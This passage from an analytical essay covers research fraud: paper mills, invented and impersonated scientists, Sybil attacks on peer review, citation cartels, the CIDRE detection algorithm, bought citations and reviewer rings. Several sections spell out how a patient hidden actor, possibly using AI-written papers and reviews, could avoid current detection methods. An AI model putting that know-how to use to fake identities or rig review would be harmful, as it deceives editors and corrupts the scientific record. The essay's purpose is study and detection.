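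Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected mill papers that the researchers could match to a publication database. Extrapolating, the researchers expect only about 25% will ever be retracted. Reese Richardson told Chemistry World (*Uncovering the fraudsters and their schemes responsible for polluting the scientific literature*) that more than half of each year's studies could be fraudulent within a decade.

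That forecast deserves caution because the researchers extrapolated from data that ended around 2020 and could count only reported fraud. If more people looked for mill papers each year, the number of known ones would have risen even if the mills' output had stayed constant. In the more recent cancer study, the number of flagged papers grew exponentially until 2022 and then fell slightly. Scancar and colleagues suggest that publishers may be winning, that mills may have switched to AI-written text the model does not recognise, or that PubMed had not yet listed all the latest papers. The first two explanations have opposite implications, and the data are not enough to tell which is right.

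### Whether mills steer fields

A paper mill with no stake in a field's conclusions can still affect what the field appears to be working on, because some subjects suit mills better than others.

Richardson and colleagues compared several subfields of RNA biology that were close in subject and size. They used errata (published corrections) as a baseline and found similar rates in each subfield, between 1.5% and 2.5% of papers. Retraction rates varied far more. The rate was about 0.1% for the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9, but it peaked at around 4% for long noncoding RNAs and for microRNAs in cancer, neither of which carry instructions for making proteins. Honest mistakes are unlikely to explain such a gap between subfields with similar rates of errata. However, some of the gap may arise because people who look for fraud already suspect noncoding RNA papers and may check them more closely.

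Lou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *The landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* that retractions were most common for papers on the least-studied RNAs. Journals had retracted 20.2% of papers on microRNAs that ten or fewer papers mentioned, compared with 1.92% of papers in the whole field. Fewer than half of the field's retractions had a known link to mills, so these rates also include other kinds of misconduct and error. Still, an obscure molecule suits someone inventing results, because few reviewers know enough about it to object. Mills have many to choose from, since scientists have extensively studied only about 2,000 of the more than 100,000 human noncoding RNA genes.

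Lou and colleagues also mapped papers by the similarity of their abstracts. In one tight cluster of 452 papers, 92% had "osteosarcoma" (a bone cancer) in the title. They ran an image checker on 325 papers from the same area that nobody had retracted or criticised, and it found suspected duplicate images in 38%. Anyone counting papers would get the misleading impression that many teams had independently taken an interest in osteosarcoma.

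Paper mills steer a field in the full sense only if they cause honest researchers to change direction, and the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. Frank Cackowski and Steven Zielske, at Wayne State University in Detroit, ran experiments based on a 2018 paper that linked a molecule called SNHG1 to the reactions they were studying in prostate cancer. They found no link, and Zielske noticed that two graphs in the paper, supposedly for different cells, were identical. The journal retracted the paper. Jennifer Byrne, a co-author of several of these studies, closed her cancer laboratory in 2017 because genes she had studied for two decades had become a target for fake papers. Both cases come from *Telltale Data Signs of Bogus Scientific Papers and Fraudulent Academic Research*, an article published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). False papers affected what these researchers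 worked on, but nobody needed to intend that.

Some paper mill articles are used as evidence in systematic reviews, which combine many studies to guide medical practice. Tang and Cai (2025), in *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, checked 200,000 life-science reviews and found that 299, or 0.15%, had used retracted mill papers. Most had used only one. The count excludes mill papers that have not been retracted, which are probably the majority. Tang and Cai did not test whether the papers changed any review's conclusions.

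*Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* tested this for medical trials that journals had retracted for any reason. Removing those trials from the analyses that had included them changed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of those analyses. False papers can therefore change a review's conclusion, but the known ones get into few reviews.

Papers from mills also reach people outside research. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with authors from the "Pharmakon Neuroscience Network", a scheme for selling authorship. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited them. However, citations can exaggerate influence. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports on a study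 of 33,159 cancer papers, in which about 4,000 suspect papers received 50 to 100% more citations than the others but had fewer readers. Many of those citations came from other suspect papers.

### What a patient actor would not show

Most of these methods start from papers that somebody has already found to be bad. The editor test counts retractions, critical comments or tortured phrases, the image network is built from PubPeer reports, and the cancer model was trained on retracted papers. Suppose the 20 proxies promoting method A in the field of 10,000 researchers each publish one or two original papers describing real experiments. Nobody retracts them or reports their images, so the methods have nothing to start from.

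Paper mills also leave traces because they work quickly and need customers. They have to advertise authorship to strangers, whose names then appear together on papers although they have never worked together. The hidden actor's proxies could instead publish with their usual colleagues. They could also spread their papers over several years and publishers, which would remove the concentration that exposed the image modules.

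Quick journal decisions are weak evidence even of paper mill activity. Richardson and colleagues flagged 88 *PLOS ONE* editors for accepting unusually many papers within 30 days, but few authors were especially likely to have those editors handle their papers. The journal had also once encouraged editors to work fast. An actor with sound papers could wait for ordinary review and would not need to bribe anyone.

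Proxies who fabricate their results take more risk, because other laboratories may fail to repeat those results. But a failed experiment has many possible explanations, and the identical graphs were what made Zielske suspicious of the SNHG1 paper itself. Someone making only 20 papers can give each one its own data and images. Scancar and colleagues expect AI to make fabricated text harder to recognise, which would give mills some of the same advantage.

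An investigator could replace retracted papers in the editor test with papers that favour method A, and would find editors who accept more of them than expected by chance. Most would be specialists in A, who can honestly accept dozens of these papers because journals send them submissions on the subject. The test works better with retractions because honest editors rarely accumulate many.

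## Invented and impersonated scientists

A hidden actor with sound papers can avoid the traces that paper mills leave, but it still needs names to put on the papers. Inventing 20 scientists avoids the cost of recruiting real ones and the risk that one of them will reveal the scheme.

Open collective pseudonyms, unlike invented and impersonated scientists, do not deceive people. A changing group of mostly French mathematicians has published as Nicolas Bourbaki since the 1930s. Bourbaki had a large influence on how mathematicians write, and mathematicians knew that the name stood for a group. In 2020 French researchers began listing "Camille Noûs" as a co-author on their papers to emphasize that research is a collective effort. The Next Web's *Fake science is getting faker* contrasts this with authors who invent a colleague to fake an international collaboration.

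### Invented authors, editors and reviewers

In 2010 the French computer scientist Cyril Labbé made an invented scientist, Ike Antkare, one of the most cited in the world. As Labbé explained in *One of the Great Stars in the Scientific Firmament*, he used SCIgen, a program that writes nonsense computer science papers, to make 100 papers that each cited all 100. If all the citations were counted, Antkare would have 100 papers with 100 citations each, and so an h-index of 100. Because Google Scholar indexed only papers that cited something already in its index, Labbé made one more document that cited real papers and had the other 100 cite it. Antkare's h-index reached 94, higher than Albert Einstein's 84.

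The trick worked again in 2023, when researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi invented an expert on fake news and had ChatGPT write the expert's papers. Within months Google Scholar ranked this person 36th in the field by citations, with an h-index of 19, according to Library Learning Space (2024). Reese Richardson, who led the paper mill study described above, generated 12 papers by a cat named Larry and 12 by other invented authors (Richardson, 2024). Each of the second 12 cited all of Larry's, which gave the cat 144 citations. A year later Richardson (2025) complained that Google still seemed to have done nothing about citation manipulation. These stunts show that a nonexistent person can have impressive citation metrics, but not that any scientist believed the papers or changed direction because of them.

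Invented scientists have held editorial posts too. Burkhard Morgenstern, a bioinformatician at the University of Göttingen, was tired of emails from junk journals, so he offered them the services of Hoss Cartwright, an invented scientist named after a cowboy in the television series *Bonanza*. Cartwright had a doctorate in "Studies of Dunnowhat" and had never published a paper. Five journals put him on their editorial boards, and several conferences invited him to speak, according to Nautilus' *Why Fake Data When You Can Fake a Scientist?*. But journals that would appoint someone with these credentials have little influence over a serious field.

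Beatriz Ychussie, an invented mathematician supposedly at Roskilde University in Denmark, was credited with writing four papers and reviewing others in 2015 and 2016. She was one of 26 fictitious authors and reviewers that a paper mill used to place 55 articles in four Springer Nature mathematics journals, according to Nature's *How to spot fake scientists and stop them from publishing papers*. Some journals let authors suggest reviewers, so a mill can suggest an invented one with an email address it controls. Nature adds that publishers find fictitious reviewers more often than fictitious authors. This is worrying because readers can look up an author but rarely learn who reviewed a paper.

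Mills also add invented co-authors to real people's papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who investigates suspicious papers, came across Nicholas Zafetti of Clemson University, with at least nine publications, and Giorgos Jimenez of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, with 12. Neither seems to exist, Retraction Watch reported. For Better Science (2022) suggests two motives for such inventions: a Western name reassures editors who distrust papers from Asia, and the same name can later serve as a reviewer. (Some also add citations to a paying customer's work.)

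A case from 2013 comes closest to a hidden actor with convincing science. A paper in a biochemistry journal, which listed five authors at the University of Thessaly in Greece, reported that raising the levels of two little-studied proteins in fat cells improved the metabolism of mice. The editor-in-chief later called the paper "impeccable". Bruce Spiegelman, a cell biologist at Harvard, recognised findings that he had presented at about six meetings but not yet published. He could find no trace of the authors, and the university confirmed that none had ever worked there. Their surnames resembled those of real obesity researchers.

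Spiegelman believed that the data were invented and that somebody wanted to damage his laboratory. Two months after he complained, nobody had named a culprit, according to Scientific American's *Mystery over Obesity 'Fraud'*. The only clue in the manuscript was a non-academic email address. Spiegelman became suspicious because he recognized the results as his own. If the paper had reported equally plausible results that came from no laboratory, no reader would have had that reason to suspect it.

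### Impersonated scientists

An impostor who uses a real scientist's name also gets that person's publication record. OpenReview is a nonprofit platform that handles reviewing for most of the top AI conferences. In 2024 and 2025, its staff discovered 94 false reviewer profiles, which Shah, Bok and colleagues (2025) describe in *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review*.

In this scheme, a dishonest author volunteered as a reviewer under another researcher's name, listing that researcher's employer and papers. The organisers accepted what looked like a qualified reviewer. The author then tried to get their own submission to review, either by bidding for it (conferences ask reviewers which papers they would like) or by adjusting the profile so that the matching software assigned it to them. If this worked, they wrote a favourable review of their own paper.

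Someone had clicked the confirmation link that OpenReview sent to each of the 94 email addresses. Ninety-two belonged to reputable universities and two to defunct institutions. Many universities let members and visitors create extra addresses, so an impostor could make one that looked like a colleague's. Many conferences also reuse the previous year's reviewer list, so an impostor who escapes notice once may receive invitations for years.

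These impostors reviewed for their own benefit, so each false profile led to a paper whose author gained from it. A hidden actor could have its false reviewers support papers by unrelated, honest people who happened to favour method A, and investigators would then have no beneficiary to look for.

The practice also occurs outside computer science. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, one journal retracted 45 papers by a Brazilian toxicologist who had suggested real scientists as reviewers but given false email addresses for three of them. Retraction Watch reports that a university investigation in Hong Kong found that a professor had edited special issues of two journals through a former student's email account. The professor could therefore accept papers as an editor under the name of someone with a real academic history.

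Unlike an invented scientist, an impersonated one may find out about the deception. In December 2023 an obscure journal published an article on business strategy under the name of Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering in Athens. A colleague asked him about it the following September. Spinellis (2025), in *False authorship*, examined the journal's 53 articles with the fewest in-text citations and judged at least 48 of them to be AI-generated. Several carried the names of professors at well-known universities, two of whom had died years before. The contact addresses were often wrong, probably so that readers could not reach the supposed authors.

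Impersonation is exposed sooner when the victim is famous. In April 2026 the cardiologist Eric Topol, who has more than a million followers on social media, discovered a paper under his name that he had not written. The paper, the journal and its publisher vanished from the web within hours of his complaint, according to Dominy (2026) in *Identity Theft in Academia*. Less famous victims depend on luck to find out. Ariel Karlinsky, a doctoral student in Jerusalem, learned that someone had submitted his work to a conference in Moldova only because the organisers wrote to the address printed in his paper instead of the one the impostor had used (Retraction Watch, *‘Confusing and frankly, disturbing’*). Scientists are even less likely to learn that someone has impersonated them as a reviewer.

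### The Sybil problem

Computer scientists call one party's use of many false identities a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers networks that copy a file or repeat a calculation on several strangers' computers, so that one bad machine can do little harm. This protection fails if several of the strangers are the same party, and participants see only one another's identities, not the parties behind them. Douceur proved that without a trusted authority to ensure that each party has only one identity, a party can always pose as several, except under conditions that no large system is likely to meet.

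Without an authority, the only direct way for two entities to prove they are different is to do something that one could not do alone. Douceur showed why such tests fall short:

- An entity with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass the test under ρ names.
- If the tests happen at different times, the entity can reuse the same resources and create as many names as it likes.
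- If the system admits anyone whom *q* existing members vouch for, then *q* dishonest members can admit an unlimited number of invented ones.
- If *N* honest members test newcomers at different times, even the weakest dishonest entity can convince a different group of *q* members under each name, and so gain about *N* ÷ *q* names. With 10,000 members and two vouchers, that is 5,000.

The scarce resource in publishing is mostly the time and skill needed to write papers and reviews. Editors do not test all their reviewers at once, and one competent person can write five reviews under five names in the weeks a conference allows. An actor whose AI systems can write reviews has far more of this resource than any single scientist, and could use it to maintain many more false identities.

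When a hidden actor invents reviewers, the harm grows faster than the number of names. Suppose a speciality has 1,000 reviewers, of whom 20 are the actor's proxies, and an editor picks three at random for each paper. The chance that at least two of the three are proxies is about 0.11%. If each proxy also controls four invented reviewers, the actor has 100 of the 1,080 names, and the chance of a majority rises to 2.4%. The actor has five times as many names but gets a majority more than 20 times as often. In those cases, the editor believes that three people have judged the paper independently, when one party has written at least two of the reports.

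Citation counts are even more vulnerable to manipulation than reviews. An editor at least chooses reviewers and reads what they write, but a database counts a citation from any paper it indexes. The 12 invented authors' papers that cited Larry the cat amounted to a small Sybil attack on Google Scholar.

Douceur's proof assumes that the parties can only exchange messages. Scientists can also meet, and he notes that methods for establishing people's identities online generally depend on some contact in the physical world. Asking all of a conference's reviewers to come to one room at the same hour would be a good Sybil test, because nobody could attend as two people. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* similarly concludes that only trusted certification could eliminate the attack completely, and that in practice this requires somebody to check people manually or in person. Shah and colleagues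 point out that the ORCID identifier system does not verify who people are or stop them from registering twice.

### Cheap pseudonyms

A reputation system can work without knowing who people are, as long as they have something to lose. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), the economist Eric Friedman and the information scientist Paul Resnick modelled what happens when people can discard a bad reputation by taking a new name. In their model, members of a large group meet in random pairs, round after round, and each can cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, two cheats get nothing, and someone who cheats a cooperator gets 2 while the victim loses 1. Everyone can see the past behaviour attached to each name. If names are permanent, members can punish cheats, and nearly everybody cooperates.

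If new names are free, a cheat can come back as a newcomer. The remedy is for established members to treat newcomers badly for a while, so that nobody wants to become one again. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. They prove that in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better. When a share α of the members leaves each round and new people replace them, the best average score is

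1 − α ÷ (2 − α)

When α = 0.1, this is about 0.95, compared with 1 when names are permanent. The loss comes mainly from mistreating honest newcomers, because nobody can distinguish them from cheats who have returned under new names.

Newcomers to science have to earn trust. Reviewers are harder on unknown authors, and editors like to see a publication record before they invite someone to review. This discourages people who would cheat once and come back under a new name, but a patient hidden actor can publish dull, competent papers under an invented name for three years and then have an established researcher's record. AI makes those papers easier to write. The 94 impostors at AI conferences skipped this process by taking over records that other people had built up.

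The members in Friedman and Resnick's model also know when someone has cheated them. If a hidden actor's papers are sound and its reviews are reasonable, its proxies do nothing that others would recognise as cheating, so they keep their good reputations.

Another option is to charge for each new name, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would also keep out poor honest people. A well-funded actor could easily afford it. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that gives each person one pseudonym per community that can't be replaced. Cryptography can keep even the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom.

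Such a scheme would suit science better than a rule requiring real names, because some honest people need pseudonyms. Many PubPeer critics use them. So does Smut Clyde (2020), a blogger and self-described amateur mathematician who exposed a series of fraudulent mathematics papers that had all passed expert review despite their fake formulas and co-authors.

### An AI author receives an invitation to review

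In 2025 Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal, researchers in Sweden, Canada and Belgium, gave an AI system an academic identity to see how the scholarly world would respond. They named it Rachel So, an anagram of "e-scholar", and described the experiment in *Project Rachel* (2026). They used AI tools, later including Anthropic's Claude 4.5, to write papers of about ten pages on subjects such as AI authorship and journal policy. Journals and preprint servers do not accept AI authors, so the researchers put the papers on an ordinary website, where Google Scholar indexed them. They also gave So a Google Scholar profile.

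Between March and October, So published more than ten papers. On 16 August the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited her to review a manuscript, apparently without realising that she was an AI. Ten days later a bachelor's thesis at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden cited one of her papers. In November the AI search engine Perplexity ranked another of her papers as its top source for journals' policies on AI-generated content.

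Monperrus and colleagues declined the invitation and did not tell the editor that So was invented, so nobody knows whether the journal would have checked her identity before accepting a review. Her one citation, by an undergraduate, shows little influence. The project followed a single invented author for a few months, and no journal published any of her work. Still, it shows that an editor may invite a review from a scientist whose papers are all self-hosted.

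So's papers also stated that she was "an AI scientist", though her Google Scholar profile did not. The editor and the student either did not read the statement or did not mind it. A hidden actor would leave it out, but would also want its papers in real journals, where it would have to deceive more people for longer.

### Names that language models favour

An operator who lets a language model name invented scientists may be detectable, because some models often reuse the same names. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked different versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini to invent experts, using 30 prompts for each type of request. When asked for one expert, Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) chose the name Elena Vasquez in 66% of answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Aris Thorne in 93%. When asked for two, Claude Sonnet 4 paired Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen in 23% of answers. Real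 people have these names too, so Brzozowski and Chung also checked whether anyone of that name worked in the stated field at the stated institution.

They then searched academic databases for the names. The largest find was on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, where anyone can upload a paper and receive a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals use. Brzozowski and Chung searched for two nonexistent journals that had appeared beside the invented authors, and found 1,655 records attributed to these journals. The most frequent author, with 77 papers, was Elena Vasquez, although they had not searched for her name.

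The uploaders gave the papers publication dates from 2020 to 2023. But timestamps from DataCite, which registers Zenodo's DOIs, showed that 99% of the records dated from March and April 2026, with 991 from March alone. None of the 1,655 records linked to a journal's original DOI, as an honest researcher uploading an old paper years later normally would.

Nobody seems to have been misled so far. In May 2026 Brzozowski and Chung found none of the records in Semantic Scholar, a large search engine for papers, though any database that collects DataCite's records could import them. A profile for "Mei-Lin Zhang" on the networking site ResearchGate had no citations. It had a verified university email address and listed 35 papers on subjects from oil refineries to farming, some with Elena Vasquez or Aris Thorne as co-author.

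These traces expose people who did not bother to choose names. They could have removed the first clue by typing in 20 ordinary names and the second by giving the true upload date. The names also change with the models. By Claude Sonnet 4.6, Elena Vasquez appeared in only 6% of answers about one expert, and the couple had disappeared. Brzozowski and Chung think Anthropic suppressed the names deliberately, though the decline alone cannot show that. Investigators can look for favoured names, but they have to repeat the search for each new model. A favoured name also suggests only which model produced a paper, not who used it.

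### What an invented scientist lacks

Most of the invented scientists in these cases failed a simple check with their supposed employer. Clemson University reviewed Zafetti's case within about a month of Magazinov's complaint and contacted the journals. The University of Thessaly had no record of the five obesity researchers, and the University Clinic in Ulm told For Better Science that it had never heard of two clinicians who listed it as their workplace. The check helps only if someone makes it and then acts on the answer. The Ulm clinic showed no interest in requesting corrections, and most of Zafetti's and Jimenez's papers were still in print when Retraction Watch wrote about them.

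Colleagues are harder to fake than a line on a CV. A real professor at Clemson has students, office neighbours and former co-authors in the same country. Zafetti's co-authors were almost all in China, which was one of the things that made Magazinov suspicious. An actor could also invent colleagues, but each would need their own history, and a university could deny having an invented department. Claiming to be an independent researcher avoids the need for an employer but looks less credible.

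An invented scientist is harder to sustain in fields that depend on laboratories. Biologists ask one another for cell lines and send students to learn techniques, and an invented biologist would soon struggle to explain repeated refusals. A theorist needs only a computer, which may be one reason the Ychussie mill could operate in mathematics. Conferences are a problem in every field. Hoss Cartwright received invitations to speak, but accepting one would have required someone to appear. An actor could hire a person to play the part or appear only by video, but either would give investigators a witness or a recording to examine later.

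These gaps limit how much an invented scientist can steer. The 20 proxies in the field of 10,000 could publish, cite and review even if all of them were invented, but they could not easily win a professorship, run a research group or sit on a hiring committee. Those positions can let a person influence a field for decades. An actor would get the most out of invented scientists by using them for work that nobody has to watch, such as reviewing, and leaving the rest to real people.

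## Citation cartels and reviewer rings

A hidden actor's proxies, whether real or invented, are more useful if they help one another. They can cite one another's papers to raise their standing, and favourably review one another's submissions to get more of them published. Each citation or review links two people or two journals, so investigators look for groups with suspiciously many links.

### Telling a cartel from a school of thought

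A citation cartel is a group of authors or journals that cite one another more than their subject explains, in order to raise their standing. Members of a school of thought, who share a method or theory, also cite one another heavily because they use one another's results. Twelve people developing the same method will mostly cite one another, just as twelve people who have agreed to trade citations will.

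Citation cartels differ from honest mutual citation in whether the authors would have cited the same papers if citations did nothing for anyone's standing. Readers cannot tell this from a reference list, and the authors may not know themselves, since someone can cite a friend's paper both because it is relevant and because the friend will return the favour. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, call it virtually impossible to be certain whether someone cites out of necessity or to game the system.

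Some evidence does help, though none of it is decisive.

| Evidence | School of thought | Cartel | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Papers use the work they cite | Many citations are off the subject or appear only in the reference list | A careful cartel can cite relevant papers |
| Age of the cited papers | Old and new | Mostly from the two years that count towards the impact factor | Fast-moving fields also cite recent work |
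| Origin of the citation | The authors chose it | A reviewer, editor or broker asked for it | Honest reviewers suggest references too, and most reviews are secret |
| Response when the reward ends | The citations continue | The citations stop | Honest authors may cut back to avoid suspicion |

### How CIDRE works

By 2019 Clarivate had suspended 46 pairs of journals, involving 55 journals, from its annual Journal Citation Reports because of excessive citations between them. Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2021), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, describe an algorithm called CIDRE (for "citation donors and recipients") that can also find larger groups. It has five steps:

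1. Build a network of journals for each year. The link from journal *i* to journal *j* is the number of times that papers in *i* cite papers that *j* published in the previous two years. These are the citations that count towards *j*'s impact factor.
2. Calculate how many citations to expect. CIDRE sorts journals into communities, which roughly match research fields, according to who cited whom over 20 years. The expected number from *i* to *j* is the number of citations from *i*'s field to *j*'s field, times *i*'s share of all the citations its field gives, times *j*'s share of all the citations its field receives. If the answer is below 1, CIDRE uses 1.
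3. Keep only the excessive links. A Poisson distribution gives the chance of a count at least as high as the real one, and CIDRE applies the same correction for multiple tests as the study of *PLOS ONE* editors. It also requires that more than half of *i*'s citations to *j*, counting papers of any age, fall within the two-year window.
4. Score each journal. The donor score is the share of a journal's citations that go to the rest of the group through excessive links. The recipient score is the share of the citations it receives that come from the rest of the group through such links.
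5. Start with every journal in the group, remove those with both scores below 0.15, and recalculate until no more drop out. Each connected set of journals that remains is a suspicious group if its members exchanged more than 50 citations.

Suppose the journals in one field give 10,000 of these citations a year, all to one another. Journal P gives 200 of them (2%) and journal Q receives 150 (1.5%), so P should cite Q about 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.015 = 3 times. The table adds two more journals, R and S.

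| Link | Citing journal gives | Cited journal receives | Expected | Actual | Excessive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P to Q | 200 | 150 | 3 | 60 | Yes |
| S to Q | 1,000 | 150 | 15 | 50 | Yes |
| P to R | 200 | 300 | 6 | 9 | No |

Chance alone would produce nine or more citations from P to R about 15% of the time, so CIDRE ignores that link. S has a donor score of 50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.05 and receives no excessive citations, so CIDRE removes it. This lowers Q's recipient score from 110 ÷ 150 = 0.73 to 60 ÷ 150 = 0.40. P's donor score is 60 ÷ 200 = 0.30. Both scores are above the 0.15 threshold, so CIDRE reports P and Q as a group.

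The result depends on where the algorithm draws the boundaries of a field. Suppose P, Q and a few neighbours have cited one another so consistently that CIDRE treats them as a separate field. This field gives 400 citations and receives 400, and 320 of these are internal. The expected number from P to Q is then 320 × (200 ÷ 400) × (150 ÷ 400) = 60, which equals the actual number.

So CIDRE can avoid flagging an established school of thought that has its own journals. But it could miss a cartel that has lasted long enough to look like a field, and it might flag a young school inside a larger field.

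### What CIDRE found

CIDRE found 184 groups of journals between 2010 and 2019, averaging four journals each. To test it, Kojaku and colleagues took the pairs of journals that Clarivate had suspended and merged those that overlapped, which gave 22 groups. CIDRE found 12 of the 22, 11 of them by the year of the suspension. Three standard methods for finding communities in networks found none.

The ten groups that CIDRE missed had fewer internal citations in the database, which sometimes lacked retracted papers. CIDRE missed one of them because its citations came from two retracted papers that were not in the database. When the researchers added those papers back, CIDRE found the group.

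CIDRE flagged 159 groups whose journals Clarivate had not suspended. Nobody knows how many of these groups are cartels, so the algorithm has no known false-alarm rate. Some are clearly innocent. The *Keats-Shelley Journal* publishes an annual bibliography of writing on the Romantic poets. The 2015 bibliography has 40 pages of references and cites seven other literary journals so often that their impact factors would fall by at least 57% without those citations. In another group, two crystallography journals gave 594 citations to a paper describing a widely used program because they required authors who used the program to cite the paper.

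Another case is harder to explain by shared interests. Two mathematics journals had the same chief editor, and about a third of one journal's papers in 2019 cited recent papers in the other. Of the 126 people who wrote those papers, 107 had never cited the other journal before. Members of a school of thought would normally know its literature already, so this looks more like a response to a request from someone at the journal. But CIDRE cannot show whether anyone made such a request. Kojaku and colleagues intend the algorithm to support expert judgment, not replace it.

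The suspensions are a rough test of motive. CIDRE detected seven of the groups in several years before Clarivate suspended them, but none of them more than a year afterwards. Researchers who cited one another only because the work was useful would have had little reason to stop.

### Buying citations

Members of a cartel trade citations with each other, but some people buy them. Ibrahim and colleagues found a company offering an "H-index & Citations Booster" and paid it $300 for 50 citations to the invented fake-news expert described earlier. All 50 appeared within 40 days, in five papers. Four of the papers discussed the politics of fake news but appeared in the same special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. In two of the five papers, the text did not mention any item in the reference list.

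There is a market for this because universities look at the numbers. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed academics at ten leading universities, and most of the 574 who replied said they considered citations when judging candidates. Of those, more than 60% got the figures mainly from Google Scholar. (Only about 2% of the people they contacted replied.)

Citations bought in bulk leave a pattern that Ibrahim and colleagues measure with a variant of the h-index. A scientist's citation concentration index, or *c*²-index, is the largest number *n* such that *n* papers each cite the scientist at least *n* times. Five suspicious authors they examined scored between 23 and 45. In a larger database, 99% of scientists with at least 100 citations scored 12 or less.

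Some Nobel laureates have an index above 40, because other scientists often cite many of their papers together. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore multiply the index by the share of a scientist's citations that come from those *n* papers. Someone with an index of 40 who gets a tenth of their citations from those papers has an adjusted score of 4. No laureate had an adjusted score above 2, while 485 scientists scored 5 or more. The researchers warn that a high score does not prove misconduct, since a pioneer could honestly receive dozens of citations from one paper. A careful buyer could keep the score low by paying for one citation in each of 50 papers.

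An anonymous account in For Better Science's *The citation payola* (2025) describes a scheme that spreads citations out in this way. Clients pay a broker a fee to add their papers to a pool. When a client writes a new manuscript, the broker chooses papers in the same broad area from the pool for the client to cite. Other clients later cite this client's papers in the same way.

No two clients have to cite each other or even know of each other, and only the broker can see that the citations are connected. One anonymous account cannot show how common such pools are. But an algorithm that looks for small groups exchanging citations could easily miss one, because the favours pass through a broker who is not in the citation network.

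Paper mills also use citations as rewards. *Fake publications in biomedical science* reports at least 12 cases in which mills rewarded editors for publishing fabricated papers. The rewards included citations to the editor's journal in other fabricated papers. In the study of 33,159 cancer papers mentioned earlier, suspected mill papers may have raised one journal's two-year citation rate by 10 to 21% a year, according to 许 (2026) in *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大*. These figures are uncertain because some of the suspected papers may be genuine.

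### Invented authors who cite real people

Papers written to deliver citations can list invented authors. *Fake Authors, Real Citations*, in The Scientist, reports that Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, was checking who had cited her when she found a reworded copy of one of her own preprints. None of its six listed authors was real, though three had the same affiliations as O'Brien and her two co-authors. Many of its references were unrelated to its subject.

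O'Brien's co-authors, Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes, looked up the researcher who gained most from those references. One of his conference papers had 91 citations, all but four from preprint servers. Fifteen of the citing papers were on SSRN, which the publisher Elsevier owns. Liebel quickly found the genuine papers these had copied by searching for distinctive terms that a language model was unlikely to change. SSRN has since removed all 15.

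The person who gained the citations denies any involvement and says he reported the papers himself. Another researcher, whom the first fake paper cited often, also denied responsibility and asked SSRN to remove the paper. Liebel and Baltes acknowledge that someone could use such a scheme to discredit a colleague. A hidden actor promoting method A could therefore buy conspicuous citations for a leading supporter of method B and wait for someone to notice. The citation network would look the same as if the supporter had bought them.

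Deleting fake papers may not undo their effect on citation counts. When one preprint server deleted the papers by Ibrahim and colleagues' invented expert, Google Scholar kept counting their citations. A seller can therefore upload a paper, wait for Google Scholar to index it and then delete it, leaving little for an investigator to read. About a third of the articles that cited the five suspicious authors were no longer on their original servers.

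### Reviewers who ask for citations

Reviewers can get citations from authors who aren't part of a cartel. In 2021 the biomedical engineer Hung-Wen Chiu submitted a paper on medical images to *PLOS ONE*. Both reviewers asked him to cite two papers by the editor handling it, Thippa Reddy Gadekallu, and two by one of Gadekallu's collaborators. Chiu thought none of the four was particularly relevant. He added one, and Gadekallu accepted the paper five days after Chiu resubmitted it, according to Retraction Watch (2026).

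María de los Ángeles Oviedo García, an economist at the University of Seville, examined 31 public review reports and found that reviewers working with Gadekallu recommended his papers 35 times and his co-authors' papers 79 times. Gadekallu's h-index rose by 17, 23 and 19 points in three successive years, when single-digit rises are more typical. *PLOS ONE* removed him from its editorial board in 2024. He told Retraction Watch that he often relied on collaborators as reviewers, but he denies any coordination, pressure or exchange over citations.

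The review reports are better evidence than the citation counts because they show reviewers asking for particular references, but they do not show whether the reviewers had an agreement. Oviedo García could read them only because some journals publish their reviews, and she suspects that much more remains hidden. David Robert Grimes, who analysed the citation records for Retraction Watch, says no test can provide a "smoking gun" for manipulation. An unusual rise in citations is a reason to look at someone's papers and history.

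A publisher can see more than its readers can. Frontiers retracted 122 articles in five journals after its staff found a network of authors and editors who had reviewed papers without disclosing conflicts of interest and had manipulated citations. *Frontiers' Research Integrity team uncovers peer review manipulation network* (2025) says that more than 4,000 articles from the same network, published by seven other publishers, deserve scrutiny. Frontiers could not investigate those articles itself, so it offered to share its methods.

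### Rings at computer science conferences

A reviewer ring is a group of researchers who agree to give one another's submissions favourable reviews. Littman (2021), in *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research*, warned that such rings had spread well beyond one speciality. Members tell one another the titles of their papers, although reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote what. They then bid to review those papers and recommend acceptance. Organisers are unlikely to notice a ring just from knowing the people involved, because the largest conferences have up to 5,000 reviewers and 10,000 submissions (Times Higher Education, *Researchers plot promotions using conference collusion rings*).

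Littman describes a ring at an artificial intelligence conference but does not name the conference, because he thought naming it could do more harm than good. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how large the problem was. He also mentions a junior researcher in computer architecture who may have taken his own life rather than continue in a possible ring. Senior researchers had drawn some members in, and Littman hoped publicity would help those members get out. People in that position could also give investigators evidence that an analysis of bids cannot supply.

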